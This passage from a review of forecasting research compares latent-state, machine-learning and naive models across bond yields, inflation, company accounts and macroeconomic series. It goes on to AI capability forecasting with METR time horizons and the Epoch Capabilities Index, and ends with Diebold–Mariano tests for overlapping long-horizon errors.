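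A longer test gives less reason for optimism. *Forecasting the yield curve* (Caldeira, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 versions of the Nelson–Siegel model on forecasts from 1994 to 2019. Adding macroeconomic factors gave the best results for long maturities, but it reduced the reported error for the ten-year yield twelve months ahead only from 0.848 to 0.827, while a no-change forecast had an error of 0.588. (The paper labels these figures as RMSEs, but their size suggests they are MSEs.) For the shortest maturities, the best version let λ and the volatility of yields vary over time. Its error for the three-month yield twelve months ahead was 2 per cent lower than that of the no-change forecast.

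Caldeira and colleagues also confirmed that modeling the factors as random walks helps, making the models about as accurate as a no-change forecast. They cite work showing that the value of macroeconomic factors depends on whether researchers use the figures available when the forecast was made or later revisions. With the figures available at the time, models based only on past yields were more accurate than those that included macroeconomic factors.

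Combining forecasts can hedge against a change in which model works best. Wellmann and Trück averaged forecasts from the Nelson–Siegel, principal-component, AR(1) and no-change models. With equal weights, the combination's twelve-month RMSE for the three-month yield in 2009–2013 was 3.4 times that of the no-change forecast. When they gave more weight to models with smaller recent errors, the ratio fell to 0.93; it was 0.82 for the one-year yield and 1.27 for the three-year yield. From 2010 the no-change forecast received most of the weight, so the combination worked largely because it gave the factor models little weight.

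The wins at short maturities need checking. As printed, Wellmann and Trück's formula for the weights includes the errors of forecasts made up to the current origin, even twelve-month forecasts whose outcomes were not yet known. If they calculated the weights this way, the combination used data that a forecaster would not have had.

### What the newest studies find

Two other studies cover only short horizons, where a no-change forecast remains hard to beat. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026) reports one-month forecasts over 115 months. A Nelson–Siegel model with added economic factors did not beat the no-change forecast, but a random forest did. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up relationships that a linear model misses. In *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, Singh,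 Ogunfunmi and Das (2026) used 47 years of daily US yields to forecast 15, 20 and 60 business days ahead. The no-change forecast and ARIMA, a family of models that extends the AR(1), were more accurate overall than the machine-learning methods, including a large pretrained forecasting model. The results were similar at all three horizons, but the longest is only about three months, so they don't directly test the twelve-month claim.

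Kang's test does reach twelve months. It uses forecasts of US yields from 2015 to 2025 to compare Nelson–Siegel models with random forests fitted to each yield separately. Models with macroeconomic data beat the no-change forecast mainly at short maturities and in forecasts of the curve's slope. Their advantage was largest at one and three months, weaker at six and mostly gone by twelve, the reverse of the pattern Diebold and Li found.

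The original pattern reappears among the models that use only yields and forecast with autoregressions. Their advantage over the no-change forecast became clearer at longer horizons, where they also generally forecast individual yields better than the versions that include macroeconomic data. One possible reason is that US yields rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, back towards their earlier averages, which would have favoured any model that predicted such a reversion.

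Kang's results also support Diebold and Li's decision to fix λ. A more flexible version of the curve, with four factors and two decay parameters re-estimated every month, cut the typical error in fitting the yields from 0.114 to 0.028 points, but its forecasts were often much worse than a forecast of no change.

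## Evidence from inflation, company accounts and other series

Outside the bond market, some studies find that complex models improve relative to simple ones as the forecast horizon grows, and others find the opposite. This section starts with inflation because economists have long suspected that it depends on something unobserved.

### One hidden cause of inflation

According to the Phillips curve, prices tend to rise faster when unemployment is low and output is high, but its forecasting record is poor. Bargman, Medda and Sharma (2026), in *Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, cite large comparisons from 2007 and 2013 in which it did not reliably beat univariate models, which use only inflation's own past.

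Bargman and colleagues suggest that unemployment, the oil price and the other usual predictors do not each drive inflation separately. Each is an imperfect measure of a single unobserved force, the "price pressure" in the economy. This force leads many firms to raise their prices, though at different times, because changing prices is costly. With three predictors and eight quarterly lags, the model is

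pressureₜ = ω₁x₁ₜ + ω₂x₂ₜ + ω₃x₃ₜ + error

yₜ = c + β₁·pressureₜ₋₁ + … + β₈·pressureₜ₋₈ + shock

The three ωs set how much each predictor counts, and the eight βs set how strongly the pressure of each past quarter affects inflation now. With the constant c, that makes 12 coefficients. A traditional regression gives each predictor its own coefficient at each lag, so it needs 3 × 8 + 1 = 25. The first model needs fewer coefficients because it assumes that every predictor affects inflation with the same timing, which may be false. If oil prices affect inflation within a quarter and unemployment takes a year and a half, no single set of βs can be right for both.

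Price pressure is a latent state only in a loose sense. Once the weights are known, it is a weighted sum of published figures, so the model needs no Kalman filter. It does evolve over time, and to forecast several quarters ahead, Bargman and colleagues assume that it follows an AR(1), which adds a thirteenth coefficient.

### A crossover between two Phillips curves

Bargman and colleagues compared the two approaches on 3,968 combinations of predictors, each pairing a measure of economic activity with a selection of controls, such as inflation expectations, oil prices and financial conditions. They did not screen out bad combinations. The data covered US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, from 1983 to early 2025. The forecasts began in 1999, extended up to eight quarters ahead, and used the figures available when each forecast would have been made, wherever archives allowed.

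The traditional regression usually had the lower MSE at one and two quarters ahead, but the latent-variable model had the lower MSE at three. The traditional regression partly recovered at four and five quarters, probably because of a seasonal pattern left in the data. The latent-variable model was clearly better at six to eight quarters.

This is the expected kind of crossover, but the saving in coefficients, from 25 to 12, explains it less neatly than it appears to, because the 25-coefficient regression was not one of the models compared. Bargman and colleagues fitted the traditional models directly, with a separate regression for each horizon. With three predictors and one lag, each regression has four coefficients, plus any for inflation's own past. Those four are fewer than the latent-variable model has, although a full set for eight horizons needs 32.

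The latent-variable model was fitted once and iterated forward. In Marcellino and colleagues' 170 series, iterated forecasts increasingly outperformed directly fitted ones as the horizon lengthened, so some of the latent-variable model's long-range lead may come from the fitting method. The model also used eight quarters of each predictor, while the traditional version that usually did best used the fewest lags.

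Bargman and colleagues then added seven univariate benchmarks. The best forecast one quarter ahead came from an MA(1), which predicts that part of the latest surprise will reverse in the next quarter. When applied to changes in inflation, this kind of MA(1) is equivalent to the local-level model. So a latent-state model did give the best short-range forecast, but it was a very small one that they included as a simple benchmark.

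The next table gives the share of the 3,968 combinations that beat all seven univariate benchmarks.

| | 6 quarters | 7 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable model | 12% | 27% | 45% |
| Traditional regression | 2% | 0% | 4% |

The margins were small, and no combination improved significantly on the MA(1) at the 5 per cent level. Hardly any did even at the 25 per cent level. When Bargman and colleagues added an MA(1) term to the Phillips curves themselves, the latent-variable share was 32 per cent at seven quarters and 24 per cent at eight. For headline inflation, which includes food and energy, the corresponding shares were 18 and 21 per cent.

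Bargman and colleagues raise the possibility that their model wins at long range only because it is less overfitted, which would bring its forecasts closer to a naive one. They take the 45 per cent as evidence that this is not the full explanation. But they forecast the change in inflation from one quarter to the next, which is close to unpredictable two years ahead, so sensible forecasts all lie near the average change. If two forecasts are nearly the same, either may be more accurate by luck, and 45 per cent is not far from the 50 per cent expected by chance. The combinations also share predictors and cover the same years, so they amount to far fewer than 3,968 independent tests.

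### Inflation since 2020

Other work on inflation suggests that the test period can matter as much as the model. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) builds forecasts from the detailed records beneath the published averages. It reports that these forecasts were less accurate than a univariate benchmark at every horizon before 2020. After 2020 they were more accurate at 23 of 24 horizons, by about 40 per cent at the longest. Neither method predicted the surge of 2021–22. The microdata model did better afterwards because it forecast a gradual decline, while the univariate model forecast that inflation would stay high. Its long-range advantage therefore came from a single episode, much as most of the reversal in Thai inflation came from the years 2022–2024.

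Models with latent factors can also be strongest at short range. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), a dynamic factor model was close to the best for US inflation at one and three months, which fits the earlier argument about pooling. A machine-learning method that used longer lags of inflation was less accurate at those horizons but became competitive at six and twelve months. The no-change forecast did surprisingly well.

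### Company accounts up to five years ahead

A much larger test uses company accounts. In *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma*, Johnson, Jiang and colleagues (2026) forecast 78 items, such as revenue, debt and cash flow, from one to twenty quarters ahead for US companies outside the financial sector. Each model's input is the company's last twelve quarters of accounts and its industry, but not its name. Johnson and colleagues trained and tuned the models on data up to 2009 and tested them on 2010–2024.

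They score forecasts of the change in each item since the forecast origin using R², which here means skill relative to forecasting the average change. An R² of 30 per cent is a skill of 0.30. Their own model, Forma, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They compare it with other models, including a random forest, three language models, and a chain of boosted decision trees in which the forecast of each item feeds into the next.

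| Rival | Forma, 1 quarter | Rival, 1 quarter | Forma, 20 quarters | Rival, 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 39.0% | 39.8% | 22.5% | 19.3% |
| Chained boosted trees | 32.1% | 32.6% | 19.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (best language model) | 38.0% | 32.5% | 23.7% | 7.8% |

Forma's scores differ between rows because each comparison uses only the items and companies that both models cover. The random forest is slightly better at one quarter, the two are level at two quarters, and Forma leads from three quarters to twenty. Forma's MSE is about 1 per cent higher than the forest's at one quarter and 4 per cent lower at twenty. Johnson and colleagues say that Forma's lead widens with the horizon. This is true against the forest and the language models, but its lead over the boosted trees falls from 7.9 percentage points at ten quarters to 6.4 at twenty.

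All these differences are statistically significant by the study's tests, but the test period contains fewer than three separate five-year spans, however many companies it covers. The twenty-quarter scores also include only companies that were still reporting five years later. The comparison is fair because every model is scored on the same companies, but it provides little evidence about firms that failed or were taken over.

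Forma reads all twelve quarters together and produces a separate forecast for every item and horizon in one pass. It is not a latent-state model, because no equation carries a state from one quarter to the next. Johnson and colleagues describe company accounts as reflecting "latent economic states", such as a competitive advantage or a shortage of finance. Forma's hidden layers may represent such states, but the results do not show this.

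Whether Forma is the more complex model depends on how one measures complexity. It has about 0.9 million parameters, while two plainer neural networks that it beat have 3.1 and 4.2 million. The random forest is 1,560 separate forests, one for each item at each horizon. Forma shares parameters across items and horizons instead of fitting each pair alone, but this probably does not explain its long-range gains on its own, because the plainer networks share parameters too and both did worse than the forest overall. Johnson and colleagues credit Forma's architecture, which handles missing items without filling them in and lets each forecast depend on the rest of the accounts.

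Much of the improvement over a naive forecast comes from reversion to a mean, as it did for bond yields. Averaged over all horizons, the naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same quarter of the last available year, has an R² of −4.1 per cent. An AR(1)-style regression, fitted directly for each item and horizon, reaches 18.3 per cent, and Forma reaches 28.9 per cent. The regression therefore achieves about two thirds of Forma's reduction in MSE relative to the naive forecast. Johnson and colleagues attribute the rest to reversion at speeds that depend on the company's other accounts.

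Slow reversion can't fully explain these results, though. In an AR(1), skill against no change rises with the horizon, while Forma's skill against the average change falls from 39 per cent to 22.5. A likely reason is that quarterly accounts contain seasonal swings and one-off items that soon reverse, which makes the next quarter's change unusually easy to predict.

### Language models at longer range

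The language models decline steeply in the company data, and they do no better on other kinds of series. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, tested two of them on 10,000 stretches of data from 20 datasets, covering road traffic, electricity use, solar power and other subjects. The forecasts were 30 to 900 steps long. The table gives each model's average absolute error relative to that of the benchmark, the seasonal naive forecast, so a figure below 1 means the model was more accurate.

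| Model, given past values only | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pretrained forecasting models | 0.740–0.765 | 0.795–0.811 | 0.823–0.852 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 |

Both language models beat the benchmark at short range and lose to it at medium and long range. The specialised models beat it at every range, but their lead also shrinks as the range grows. This is partly because of the benchmark, since a no-change forecast made at midday is badly wrong about midnight, whereas last week's cycle may still be a good guide several weeks ahead.

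Another reason, which has little to do with forecasting, is that the language models often returned the wrong number of values at longer horizons, so Liu and colleagues had to truncate or pad the output. GPT-5.6 Sol returned the right number of values in about 40 per cent of medium and long forecasts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in no more than 2.3 per cent.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol what was about to happen, such as the size and timing of a coming shift. They told the same things to an agent built on the same language model, which could edit a ready-made forecast of the right length. The agent's error was 5 per cent lower than the language model's at short range and 23 per cent lower at long range. Producing a long, coherent string of numbers seems to be a large part of the language model's difficulty at long range.

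The absolute figures may not be typical, because Liu and colleagues kept only stretches that several leading pretrained models had forecast badly. Some datasets appear only in the short-range column. They also limited the history to ten times the forecast length at short range and three times at long range.

### How results spread across 123 economic series

Results for one series, or an average over many, can hide how often a model fails. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) report results for each of 123 monthly US series, with forecasts up to twelve months ahead from 1999 to 2024. They gave every model only the figures already published when each forecast was made, and left out forecasts for the first half of 2020.

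Their model, also called MACROCAST, is a small neural network with a latent state that it updates with each month of data. To forecast further ahead, it feeds its own predictions back in. The state has no random shocks of its own, unlike the state in a standard latent-state model. Carriero and colleagues trained the network on simulated series, then retrained it for each forecast origin on data simulated from ordinary economic models. The table gives the median ratio of each model's RMSE to that of an AR(1).

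| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

MACROCAST's median gain shrinks from 3 per cent to half a per cent. The factor model narrowly wins at one month and narrowly loses from three months on, the reverse of the pattern in Diebold and Li's yields.

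The models differ much more in the spread of their results than in their medians. MACROCAST beats the AR(1) for 86 per cent of series at one month and about 75 per cent at twelve, and its results stay close together. The share for the Bayesian vector autoregression, which shrinks its coefficients towards preset values, falls from 53 per cent at one month to 17 per cent at twelve. At twelve months, the two older models have an RMSE more than 10 per cent above the AR(1)'s for roughly a quarter of the series, and more than 50 per cent above it for a few, with the worst results for interest rates and exchange rates. The factor model's median of 1.007 does not show how badly it can do on individual series.

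The choice of target explains much of the fading. Carriero and colleagues made the series stationary, which for most meant forecasting monthly changes or growth rates. These have little persistence, so after a few months any reasonable forecast is close to the average, and the ratios approach 1.

Housing is the clear exception. The pretrained model Chronos-2 had a median RMSE 12 per cent below the AR(1)'s at one month, 20 per cent below at six and 24 per cent below at twelve. The database's standard transformations keep housing starts and building permits in log levels, which return to normal slowly enough that forecasting the return better still improves accuracy a year ahead. Carriero and colleagues also suggest that the AR(1) captures this medium-term reversion badly, but warn that Chronos-2 may have seen some of the test data in training. MACROCAST, which cannot have seen the test data,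 had a smaller lead over the AR(1) on housing, but that lead also grew, from 4 per cent at one month to 8 per cent at twelve.

Averages over 25 years hide changes in relative accuracy, as they did for bond yields. MACROCAST's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's main interest rate were much more accurate than the AR(1)'s when the Fed was cutting the rate in 2008–2009, but much less accurate when it was raising the rate in 2022–2023.

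### Ten years and beyond

Hardly anyone has tested complex models at horizons of decades, but Lunsford and West (2024) tested simple ones in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. They used 136 annual series, most of them starting in the 1870s, for ten variables, including growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. At each forecast origin, they used six univariate models to forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 or 50 years.

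Lunsford and West mainly wanted to know whether the models measured forecast uncertainty accurately. Each model produced a range that should contain the outcome 68 per cent of the time. The table shows how often it did for the median series.

| Type of series and model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably stationary, AR(1) | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Probably stationary, random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% |
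| Probably non-stationary, AR(1) | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Probably non-stationary, random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The AR(1) is reasonably reliable at 10 and 25 years for stationary series, such as GDP growth, as is the random walk for non-stationary series, such as interest rates, but no model works well at 50 years. The choice of model matters because the random walk's ranges are far too wide for growth rates and the AR(1)'s are too narrow for interest rates.

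The individual results are less reassuring than the medians. For non-stationary series at 25 years, the middle half of the random walk's results ranges from 39 to 84 per cent. With about 150 years of data, each series also provides at most ten separate ten-year forecasts and four separate 25-year ones.

The point forecasts support the earlier argument about benchmarks. For stationary series, the AR(1) was about as accurate as the historical mean. For non-stationary series, the random walk was most often the most accurate model at ten years, but it was slightly less accurate than the AR(1) at 25 years. Lunsford and West did not test latent-state models or any model that uses more than one series, so their results set a standard for such models but do not show whether those models could meet it.

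### Who wins where

Models without a latent state can also have an advantage that grows with the forecast horizon, as Forma and Chronos-2 do in some data. MACROCAST has a latent state, but on the median series it does best at one month. Persistence in the target and the choice of benchmark explain more of the differences between these studies than whether the model has a latent state. "Short" and "long" in the table are relative to each study.

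| Target | Model | Benchmark | Short range | Long range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in US core inflation | Latent-variable Phillips curve | Traditional Phillips curve | Usually loses at 1–2 quarters | Usually wins at 6–8 quarters |
| Change in US core inflation | Latent-variable Phillips curve | Best of seven univariate models | MA(1) is best at 1 quarter | 45% of versions win at 8 quarters, by small margins |
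| Inflation before 2020 | Microdata model | Univariate model | Loses | Loses |
| Inflation after 2020 | Microdata model | Univariate model | Mostly wins | Wins by up to about 40% |
| Company accounts | Forma | Random forest | Loses narrowly at 1 quarter | Wins at 3–20 quarters |
| Company accounts | Forma | Best language model | Wins | Wins by more |
| Traffic, electricity and other series | Two language models | Seasonal naive | Win | Lose |
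| 123 US economic series | Dynamic factor model | AR(1) | Wins narrowly at 1 month | Loses narrowly from 3 months |
| 123 US economic series | MACROCAST | AR(1) | Wins by 3% at 1 month | Wins by 0.5% at 12 months |
| US housing series | Chronos-2 | AR(1) | Wins by 12% at 1 month | Wins by 24% at 12 months |
| Non-stationary annual series | Random walk | AR(1) | About level at 10 years | Loses slightly at 25 years |

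## Forecasts of AI capability

In AI forecasting, the latent state is often the target itself, whereas in forecasts of inflation or company revenue it is only a means of predicting a published figure. Nobody can observe an AI system's general capability, only its scores on particular tests, so forecasters have to estimate capability before they can project it. AI researchers call these tests "benchmarks" and the systems "models", but this section calls them tests and AI systems to avoid confusion.

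### Two kinds of horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the example of GPT-4, whose time horizon is four minutes, so it has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a professional four minutes. A time horizon is different from a forecast horizon. If someone predicts in January that the best time horizon in December will be 24 hours, the forecast horizon is eleven months and the 24 hours is the predicted value.

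METR sets software engineers and AI systems the same 228 tasks. Typically about four engineers attempt each one, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 per cent of the tasks, it uses an expert's figure instead. It then fits an equation for each AI system:

log-odds of success = α − β·log₂(human time)

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success (log-odds of zero). The calculation does not use release dates, so the well-known exponential trend appears only when METR plots the time horizons against them.

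### One scale from many tests

A single test is useful for only a few years, or even months, before the best systems get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many tests by giving each AI system a capability C and each test a difficulty D on the same scale:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope a sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 tests. The systems don't all need to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

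The next table uses their capability estimates for three systems and invents three tests, each with a slope of 3.

| AI system | Capability | Score on easy test (D = 0) | Score on medium test (D = 2) | Score on hard test (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 99.2% | 23.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 99.8% | 56.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 100.0% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Only the medium test clearly separates the three systems, though the easy test would have separated earlier systems and the hard test will separate later ones.

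In latent-state terms, this is an observation equation without a state equation, because it doesn't describe how capability changes over time. Ho and colleagues model that change afterwards by fitting a straight line to the systems that set a new record when they came out. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By their conversion, that yearly rise multiplies METR's time horizon by 7.6.

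### Why the scale might help at long range

Suppose the best system today is at GPT-4.5's level and capability rises by 0.55 units a year. One forecaster extrapolates the score on the medium test at its current rate of improvement. Another extrapolates capability and converts the result into a score.

| Forecast horizon | Extending the score | Extending capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60.1% | 60.0% |
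| 12 months | 97.2% | 87.2% |
| 24 months | 137.7% | 97.3% |

The forecasts are almost identical at one month and ten points apart at twelve. If capability rises steadily, the second forecaster will tie at short range and win at long range, as Diebold and Li did with bond yields. The cause is different here, because the simple forecast fails by ignoring the test's ceiling. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the one test would also avoid that mistake. The shared scale adds a longer history, including years when this test was too hard to be informative or did not yet exist.

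Beating a no-change forecast of AI capability at long range would prove little. If capability grows steadily, any forecast of growth at less than twice the true rate beats the no-change forecast at every horizon. A trend fitted to past records is a harder benchmark to beat.

The no-change forecast is harder to beat at very short range because the record rises in steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains an updated version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the longest lead since then has been a little over three months. Suppose the record jumps by 0.15 units every three months. One month ahead, a no-change forecast is exactly right two times in three. Its average absolute error is 0.05, compared with 0.067 for a forecast that adds 0.05 a month.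 Three months ahead, the trend forecast is exactly right and the no-change forecast is always wrong by 0.15. The one-month result depends on the error measure, because the trend forecast has the lower MSE at that range too.

### Backtests of capability trends

In a backtest, which tries out a forecasting method on past dates, Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024 and found that capability rose slightly faster than the line over the next year. They attribute this to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They chose the date as a hard case. The backtest uses only one forecast origin and has no competing forecast. A strict version would also estimate every capability using only scores available in September 2024, since later results change the estimates for earlier systems.

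Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to a comparison across forecast horizons. It fits eight curves to four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and a test called WeirdML. The curves range from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It uses expanding windows to calculate the RMSE for the next release and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The main comparison, chosen in advance, is at six months.

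On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other systems gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

The two lines did well partly because of hindsight. The first window for the ECI ended in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and nobody could have known then to fit a second line. Several curves that bend upwards also did well, and the evaluation covers fewer than four separate six-month periods. All eight candidates are trend curves, so the evaluation does not show whether a latent scale beats a no-change forecast or an extrapolation of scores on a single test.

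No known backtest compares a latent-capability model with simple benchmarks at both one month and six months or more. The mechanism may be plausible, but the pattern Diebold and Li found in bond yields has not been confirmed in AI forecasting.

Forecasters have used latent capability to predict scores on particular tests. In February 2025, one group first projected a summary measure of capability from release dates, then converted it into a test score. They backtested six methods on 38 AI systems. The best method used the first principal component of the systems' test scores, which is the factor that explains the most variation in them. A method using Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, performed almost as well.

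The group then forecast success rates on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which systems fix real software bugs. For early 2026, it predicted 55 per cent for systems with a simple set-up and 85 per cent for those with more specialised help. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The higher forecast was close, but the 30-point gap between the two forecasts came from assumptions about the set-up, which cannot be predicted from a capability trend.

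### Forecasting the scores of a fixed system

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared several methods with simple benchmarks, but on a different problem. They kept the AI systems fixed and forecast how well each would do on newer questions. A fixed system's accuracy can still change because the material in the questions changes.

The data cover 19 versions of open-source systems on 12 datasets whose questions have dates, such as questions about news articles or patents. They also include published results for 28 systems on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated coding test. Every forecast was for one period ahead, either a year or a month. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points.

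| Forecast | Next year, 12 datasets | Next month, 10 datasets | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| No change | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

The historical mean, which corresponds to the usual practice of pooling all the questions into one score, is the worst forecast throughout. Exponential smoothing gives the same kind of forecast as a local-level model. On the main datasets, its error is 21 per cent lower than the no-change forecast's for the next month but 4 per cent higher for the next year, the reverse of the pattern in bond yields. A likely reason is that a monthly score is based on fewer questions than a yearly one, so there is more noise for smoothing to remove. The monthly and yearly figures also come from different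 data, so they do not show one model's forecasts at two horizons.

After grouping related versions of the same system, Thomas and colleagues found that the no-change forecast's error on LiveCodeBench rose from 8.2 points at one month to 18.7 at twelve. They did not report the other methods' errors at longer horizons, so we can't tell whether a crossover occurs.

### Two curves that fit the same past

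METR's exponential trend can look for years like a curve that later levels off. Suppose time horizons follow an S-shaped curve that at first doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate. Compared with an exponential that matches it at the start, the S-curve is 6 per cent lower 28 months before its midpoint and 20 per cent lower 14 months before. At the midpoint it is half as high, and 14 months later a fifth as high. The two curves are hard to tell apart using noisy early data, although their long-range forecasts differ greatly.

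Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell in June 2025, so by this estimate growth was already slowing. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the S-curve, because they fitted it to the time horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Both figures also measure error on the data used to fit the curves, not on later releases.

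Ge and colleagues also built a model in which capability is the product of two parts, the basic language model and its reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The midpoint is November 2024 for the basic part and June 2026 for reasoning. This model's projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026, then flatten while METR's keep rising. Ge and colleagues present the model as a plausible alternative and accept that another breakthrough could restart growth.

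Later results count against the simple S-curve. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but it is higher than would be expected if growth had been slowing since June 2025.

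The two-part model is harder to check because, according to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's plot ended in May 2026, two months before the projections diverge. The ECI could provide an indirect test. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with capability on their scale, so if time horizons levelled off, the ECI should too.

### When the measure changes

A forecast of AI capability can fail because the measure changes. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had assessed with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its task set. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 1.2 times as large on the new version. A time horizon that doubles every seven months on the old version would therefore double about every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the AI systems. The estimate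 is rough (the interval for the ratio is 1.02 to 1.39), and Costa calculates that detecting a 10 per cent difference reliably would take about 31 systems assessed on both versions.

Data are also scarce for forecasts that use computing power to predict capability. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, only seven have both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. The gaps differ between open and closed systems. All 35 systems with downloadable weights have a computing estimate but no time horizon, while most of the closed systems have no computing estimate. Nearly three quarters of the quantitative results in the audit come from METR's programme, so those results could all share the same errors.

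Even within one version, equal steps on METR's scale may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems, using the data to determine how task difficulty rises with the time people need. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's method. Where human time is a poor guide to difficulty, they suggest plotting latent ability instead of time horizon. In METR's data, this gives almost the same trend as the original plot.

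A shortage of long tasks may also make forecasts of time horizon hard to score. In January 2026, the METR employee who wrote the Planned Obsolescence post gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year. A month later, after the result for Opus 4.6, the same forecaster's guess was over 100 hours. METR's set had only 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least once. The forecaster doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure the best systems through the end of the year. Without those tasks, neither forecast could be scored reliably.

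## Testing whether a long-horizon win is real

A model can beat its benchmark at twelve months by luck. Luck matters more at long horizons because any sample contains fewer separate years than separate months. Researchers use statistical tests to judge whether a lead is too large to be luck, but the most common tests are least reliable at long horizons.

### Overlapping errors

Diebold and Li tested their yield forecasts with a method that Diebold and Mariano (1995) had proposed in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. For each forecast origin, subtract the model's squared error from the benchmark's. The result is the loss differential dₜ, which is positive when the model did better. With n forecasts and an average loss differential of d̄, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is

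DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the loss differential, and γⱼ is the covariance between loss differentials j periods apart. If the two forecasts are equally accurate and n is large, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

One month ahead, V is the variance. At longer horizons the covariances also matter because the errors overlap. Twelve-month forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of shocks, like the pairs of months in a direct regression. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, work this out for forecasts of annual GDP growth. In their autoregressive model, two errors are independent if the periods from forecast to target do not overlap, and usually dependent if they do.

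Seven years of monthly origins give 84 twelve-month forecasts. If the series is a random walk, each no-change error is the sum of twelve monthly shocks, and errors j months apart have a correlation of 1 − j/12. If the loss differentials are correlated in the same way, V is twelve times γ₀, and the 84 forecasts contain as much information as seven independent ones. A test statistic of 3 calculated without allowing for the overlap would then fall to about 0.9. Squared errors are somewhat less correlated than the errors, which with normal shocks would raise the equivalent number of independent forecasts from seven to about ten. Diebold and Li's evaluation period was also about seven years.

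The formula for V stops at lag h − 1 because the errors of optimal forecasts share no shocks at longer lags. Real forecasts are rarely optimal, so their errors can stay correlated for longer.

### Corrections for small samples

With few separate periods, the estimate of V is poor and often too low, which makes luck look like skill. It can even come out negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that multiplies the statistic by

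√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compares the result with a t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. For one-month forecasts with n = 84, the factor is 0.99, so the correction hardly matters. For twelve-month forecasts it is 0.86, which turns a significant 2.2 into an insignificant 1.9.

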